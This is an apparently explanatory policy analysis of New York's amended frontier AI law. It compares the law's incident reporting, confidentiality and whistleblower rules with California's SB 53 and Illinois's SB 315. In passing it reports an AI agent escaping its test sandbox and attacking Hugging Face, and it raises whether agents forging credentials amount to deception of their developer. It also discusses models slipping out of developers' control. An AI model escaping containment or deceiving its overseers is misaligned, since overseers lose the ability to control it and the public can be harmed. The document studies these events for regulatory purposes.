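More than 80 researchers will contribute to the centre. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) names the interim directors as Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, a vice president for research at Columbia University. The centre will use computers belonging to Empire AI, the research consortium that the amended law exempts. Empire AI has about $340 million in state funding and $160 million in private funding, according to Diario Libre. Morrisett told CBS News that the centre could study how to stop agents from escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. Such an escape led to the attack on Hugging Face.

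Neither the centre nor DIGIT has a legal right to test a model that a developer uses only internally, such as the research prototype that carried out most of the July attack. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out this possible gap in the plan but slightly overstates it, saying that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Researchers can also test any model that the public can use.

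DIGIT will hold some information about unreleased models, in the quarterly summaries and in any incident reports about internal use. It is unclear whether DIGIT could share this information with the centre. The amended law lets DIGIT send documents to governmental entities, and a state university may qualify, but Cornell and Columbia are private. DIGIT must also limit access to reports on internal use to people with authority to see them. It could perhaps hire some of the researchers as advisers or remove identifying details before sharing documents. Without such an arrangement, the centre will review companies' published frameworks but won't see the confidential evidence about whether they work, which will stay with a small office at DFS.

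### A proposal to share reports with other states

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Narayan (2026) argues that states could get more use out of these confidential safety reports by exchanging them through an existing platform for financial regulators. He says some of the most serious risks may appear before a developer releases a model, since developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. He gives the July attack on Hugging Face as an example.

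Putting the office in DFS makes this idea more practical than it would have been with the homeland security division. State financial regulators are used to supervising the same companies together, and they already share computer systems. One candidate could be the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, which states use to license mortgage lenders and money transmitters. Its users already have accounts and security checks, and the states wouldn't have to build a new system.

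The statute supports Narayan's claim that New York needs no new legislation to send reports outside the state. DIGIT may transmit both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities, and nothing limits those entities to New York. If a frontier model injured a patient in Albany and hospitals in Ohio used the same model, DIGIT could alert Ohio officials the same day, even if Ohio had no AI law of its own.

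Keeping the reports confidential would be harder. New York can exempt a document from its own public-records law, but it cannot change another state's. A report that DIGIT sent to 20 states would come under 20 different records laws, and a journalist could get it if any one of them allowed its release. The states could sign confidentiality agreements, but an agreement between agencies does not normally override a statute. Rules that protect information on a financial platform may not help either, because they were written for banks and lenders. Other states might therefore need legislation to keep a report secret, even if New York does not need it to send one.

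Another difficulty is that most states have no office like DIGIT to receive the reports. A banking regulator elsewhere may have no authority over AI and no one who can interpret a report about a model's deception. California's reports go to an emergency services office, which might not have access to a system for financial regulators. A shared platform would also increase the number of people who could leak a report or lose it to a hacker, making it harder for DIGIT to meet its duty to limit access to reports on internal use.

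The exemption from records requests is supposed to encourage candour, but a company that expected officials in 50 states to read its quarterly summary would probably keep it short and general. DIGIT could start more cautiously by sharing incident reports only where a danger continues in another state and anonymizing the summaries it shares. It could also begin with the few states that have frontier AI laws, since their officials will already be handling similar documents.

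The platform could share only what developers send to New York, so other states, too, would usually not learn that model weights had been stolen until someone had been hurt.

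## How closely does the amended law match California's SB 53?

New York copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident word for word, so an event that is reportable in one state should usually be reportable in the other. Most of the differences are in procedure. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days, and starts counting sooner. Developers there also report to an office that can write new rules. Unlike California's law, New York's act does not protect employees who report dangers.

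SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made California the first state with a statute specifically about frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for a new policy framework. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and notify the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) of critical safety incidents.

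### The shared definitions

The enrolled text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model, a frontier developer, a large frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in the same words as S8828, apart from punctuation and number formatting. Both laws therefore use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and cover the same four kinds of incident. They also require the same four items in an incident report and have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. New York's findings, like California's, list wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI.

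The two laws differ in the provisions around the definitions. New York defines a "person" as an individual or nongovernmental organization, while SB 53 does not define the word. New York also covers only models developed, deployed or operating in the state and exempts academic research at its accredited universities. SB 53 has neither limit, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may therefore apply outside California. Few universities could afford to train a frontier model, but if an accredited university in New York trained one for research, lost control of it, and someone was hurt, the university would not have to report this to DIGIT but might have to report it to Cal OES.

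Courts in the two states could also read the same words differently. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and S8828 has no such requirement. For example, if an attack could have killed hundreds of people but killed 12, it is unclear whether a catastrophic risk has "materialized". A California court would have an extra reason to choose the reading that requires a report.

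SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer whose defence contract forbade it to reveal an accident would be excused from reporting it in California. S8828 has no such exception, though federal law might still override it.

The injury condition that New York's sponsors disliked was a late change in California too. Amendments to SB 53 on 5 September 2025, less than a month before Newsom signed it, limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York then adopted the narrower wording.

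Copying from SB 53 probably also explains the wrong section number in New York's confidentiality rule. SB 53 puts the duty to submit summaries of internal-use risks in its transparency section. New York moved that duty to its reporting section, but its confidentiality rule still cites the transparency section.

### What New York changed

The table covers differences that affect incident reporting.

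| | SB 53 | Amended New York law |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts it | Discovering the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Disclosure statement | None | Required of large frontier developers |
| Assessments to pay for oversight | None | Shared among large frontier developers |
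| General power to add reporting duties | None | DIGIT may add them by regulation |
| Alternative schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer sets it | DIGIT must agree to it |
| Incidents with models below the threshold | Reporting encouraged | Not mentioned |
| Employee protections | Yes | None in the act |
| First annual report on incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

California's deadline is five times as long as New York's, which gives a company time to find the cause of an incident before reporting it to the state. A JD Supra article, *From Transparency to Oversight*, calls New York's deadline "materially more aggressive". The gap could be wider in practice because the two deadlines start running at different points. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a company could argue that it discovers an incident only once its investigators confirm it. That argument would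 be much weaker in New York, where the deadline starts running once the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

Cal OES coordinates California's disaster response, so it could act on a report itself, whereas DIGIT would have to pass an urgent one to someone else. But Cal OES has no register of the companies that owe it reports. If newspapers described an accident with an unnamed company's model, DIGIT could ask each developer on its list about it, while Cal OES would first have to work out whom to ask. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the assessments that will fund DIGIT.

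DIGIT's power to write rules could make the two laws differ more over time. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California gave no broad rulemaking authority to the agency that oversees SB 53. If the first reports in both states were too short to be useful, DIGIT could require fuller ones by regulation, while the California Legislature would have to change the statute.

The laws' fines differ only for repeat violations. A large developer that missed two reports would risk fines of up to $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. Neither law sets a fine for smaller developers that fail to report. Both states could fine a company for hiding the same incident, since neither law exempts a company that has already paid the other state's fine.

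Both laws require a summary of internal-use risks every three months unless the developer has another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer chooses the schedule and informs Cal OES in writing, while in New York it must ask DIGIT, which can refuse. A company could tell Cal OES that it will file once a year, and the state would have to argue that a year is unreasonable. The schedule could affect how soon a state learns that a model was stolen, if a summary mentions the theft. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider asking DIGIT to let them file less often.

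New York also dropped California's sentence encouraging developers to report incidents with models that are not frontier models. If a company lost control of a small distilled model in a hospital and a patient died, neither state would require a report, but California would encourage one. California's provision is weak because it carries no penalty, but it gives willing companies a place to send reports.

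Both laws let a federal reporting rule replace the state one, on nearly the same conditions. The state office must first designate the federal rule or guidance document, which must be meant to deal with catastrophic risk and have reporting standards substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The federal rule need not require reports to the state. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard breaks state law if it then fails to meet that standard. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule stops qualifying. New York also requires the developer to send DIGIT copies of its federal reports when it files them, while SB 53 does not require copies for Cal OES. A federal rule with a 15-day deadline could be equivalent to California's standard but too slow for New York's. The pending CIRCIA rule, which National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*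 (2026) expects to take effect in early 2027, probably would not qualify in either state, because it concerns cyber incidents.

### Employee protections

SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or use a contract to prevent the report. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

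Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. They must update the employee who raised a warning every month on the investigation, and share warnings with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any executive whom a warning accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the warning contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard in a civil case, that it would have acted the same way without the warning.

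These rules partly fill the gap on stolen weights. Suppose thieves copy a model that can help people make biological weapons, and nobody has yet been hurt. The company does not have to file an incident report with Cal OES. But a safety engineer who reasonably believed that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger could tell the California attorney general, and the company could not lawfully dismiss her for it. The Labor Code chapter also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the rest of SB 53. Its definition includes thefts of weights that cause only property damage and covers foundation models of any size, so staff who work on smaller models can qualify for protection.

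The New York act has no equivalent to SB 53's whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster notes. New York's findings also leave out California's statement that whistleblower protections are a key instrument of transparency. Section 740 of the Labor Law, New York's general whistleblower statute, still protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They usually have to try to raise the matter with their employer first, and the statute does not require employers to provide an anonymous reporting channel or regular updates.

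### One accident under both laws

Suppose a large frontier developer sells a model that runs the ventilation in a laboratory in Oakland, California. Customers in New York also use the model. At 09:00 on Monday 7 June 2027, the developer's engineers learn that they have lost control of the model, that fumes have injured a technician and that the model is still running the ventilation in other laboratories. At 09:00 on Wednesday, the company's lawyers formally determine that a critical safety incident has occurred.

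| What the developer must file | Where | When |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of imminent danger, under both laws | Fire department, police or another suitable authority | Tuesday 8 June, 09:00 |
| New York incident report | DIGIT | Thursday 10 June, 09:00 |
| California incident report | Cal OES | Tuesday 22 June, or Thursday 24 June if discovery means the formal determination |
| New York summary of internal-use risks, April to June | DIGIT | Friday 30 July |
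| California summary of internal-use risks | Cal OES | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule |

One urgent disclosure should satisfy both laws, because they use the same words and neither requires the authority notified to be in its own state. Oakland's fire department would be a sensible choice. If the dangerous laboratories were in several cities, the developer would do better to call each city.

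The developer must report the accident to New York even though it happened in California, because New York's law covers any frontier model in use in the state, wherever the incident occurs. The deadline for telling DIGIT about the Oakland technician would fall 12 calendar days, or eight working days, before the earliest deadline for telling Cal OES.

The New York and California annual reports due on 1 January 2028 would both include the technician's injury. Because the totals are anonymous, anyone who added the two together would unknowingly count the injury twice.

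### Does the shorter deadline set the pace?

Companies that sell a model across the country will probably use one reporting procedure built around the shortest deadline. The same engineers investigate an accident whichever state it is reported to, and one procedure is simpler to run than a different one for each state. New York and California require the same items in a report, so a company can use one report for both.

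A company's lawyers might still wait to report to California, because a report on day 15 would contain fewer mistakes than one on day three. But they would gain little by disputing when California's 15 days began. A company that has told DIGIT it reasonably believes an incident occurred would struggle to convince Cal OES that it discovered the incident a week later. If the company waits, the two states may hold different accounts of the same incident, because the company is allowed but not required to amend its New York report.

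California might still learn of the accident early, because DIGIT may send a report to any governmental entity on the day it arrives. California's authority to share reports with New York is less certain. SB 53 lets officials send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", and a California court might read that last phrase to mean only California's own agencies. SB 53 also does not mention sharing the internal-use summaries. These restrictions would limit Narayan's proposal for a shared platform, at least until California amended its law.

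New York's shorter deadline will not apply to every model. If a San Francisco company trains a prototype and uses it only in California, New York's law does not apply, and the company would have to report an accident with the prototype only to Cal OES, within 15 days. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so California's longer deadline could govern some of the models that most worry the two legislatures.

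### Illinois and the review of SB 53

Illinois enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the state attorney general. New York's June 2025 bill would also have sent reports to an emergency agency and the attorney general, but Hochul's deal made DFS the recipient instead.

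Illinois also uses the $500 million and 10^26 thresholds and gives private people no right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that the public can report incidents there too, and that a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description.

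Illinois's 24-hour rule may differ from New York's and California's. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers to the same two offices, whereas New York and California require disclosure to the police or another suitable authority. The press release may have simplified the statute, as several summaries of New York's rule did, so a careful company would notify both the state offices and local emergency services.

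Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk adds fraud to the list of crimes. The change is small, because New York and California already include theft by false pretense, which covers many frauds. The annual independent audits that LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists among the law's requirements matter more. Illinois also protects whistleblowers. An auditor or an employee could reveal an incident that a developer had not reported. New York's sponsors removed this kind of check from their bill in June 2025.

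If customers in Illinois also used the Oakland model, the developer would owe reports to two more offices. Those reports would be due on 10 June if the Illinois reporting period began at the same moment as New York's.

California's definitions could change soon. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department has been collecting public comments through a form on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident, although OpenAI, which SB 53 regulates, saw gaps in the law and proposed in August to widen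 developers' monitoring duties.

The California department's recommendations would change California's law only if the Legislature adopted them. Even then, New York's definitions would stay the same, because New York copied SB 53's wording without linking its law to later versions. New York's own review would come from DIGIT, whose first annual report is due a year after the California department's first recommendations.

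### Is there a "unified benchmark"?

When Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and Hochul promised a "unified benchmark" in December 2025. The practical case for uniform rules is strong. Engineers can learn one definition of an incident, and lawyers can use one state's rulings to predict another's. Officials can compare reports, and may see patterns across three states that one state's few cases would not reveal. Morrison Foerster expects the alignment to make complying in several states somewhat easier. Uniform laws also weaken the argument that Congress or the courts should replace a patchwork of state rules.

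The opposing case is that New York abandoned SB 53 as a benchmark while claiming to adopt it. A company that set up its procedures for SB 53 in January 2026 now has to report incidents under a deadline one-fifth as long and a different trigger. It also has to register, disclose its owners, help pay for the regulator and obtain permission for a different filing schedule. The Paypers concludes that the requirements in New York, California and Illinois "are not uniform" and will overlap from January 2027.

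This objection is right about the procedures, but it exaggerates their cost. The companies that must register have more than $500 million in revenue, so sending a second copy of a four-item report costs them little. Many companies already face a deadline close to 72 hours for reporting cybersecurity incidents. The expensive part of reporting is deciding whether an event qualifies, and the two statutes define a qualifying event in the same words.

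Uniformity also has a drawback, because both states repeat the same mistakes. Under the shared definition, companies have no reason to report a stolen model to New York or California until someone is injured. If New York had kept its own rule on stolen weights, companies would have had one more question to ask about each incident, but officials could have compared the results of the two approaches.

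The two states could still interpret their identical definitions differently. A Cal OES official said in August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack did not meet California's threshold. New York's DIGIT does not have to agree, and it could publish guidance that treats agents forging credentials as deception of their developer. A company would then have to report an event to New York that California's office had said was not reportable.
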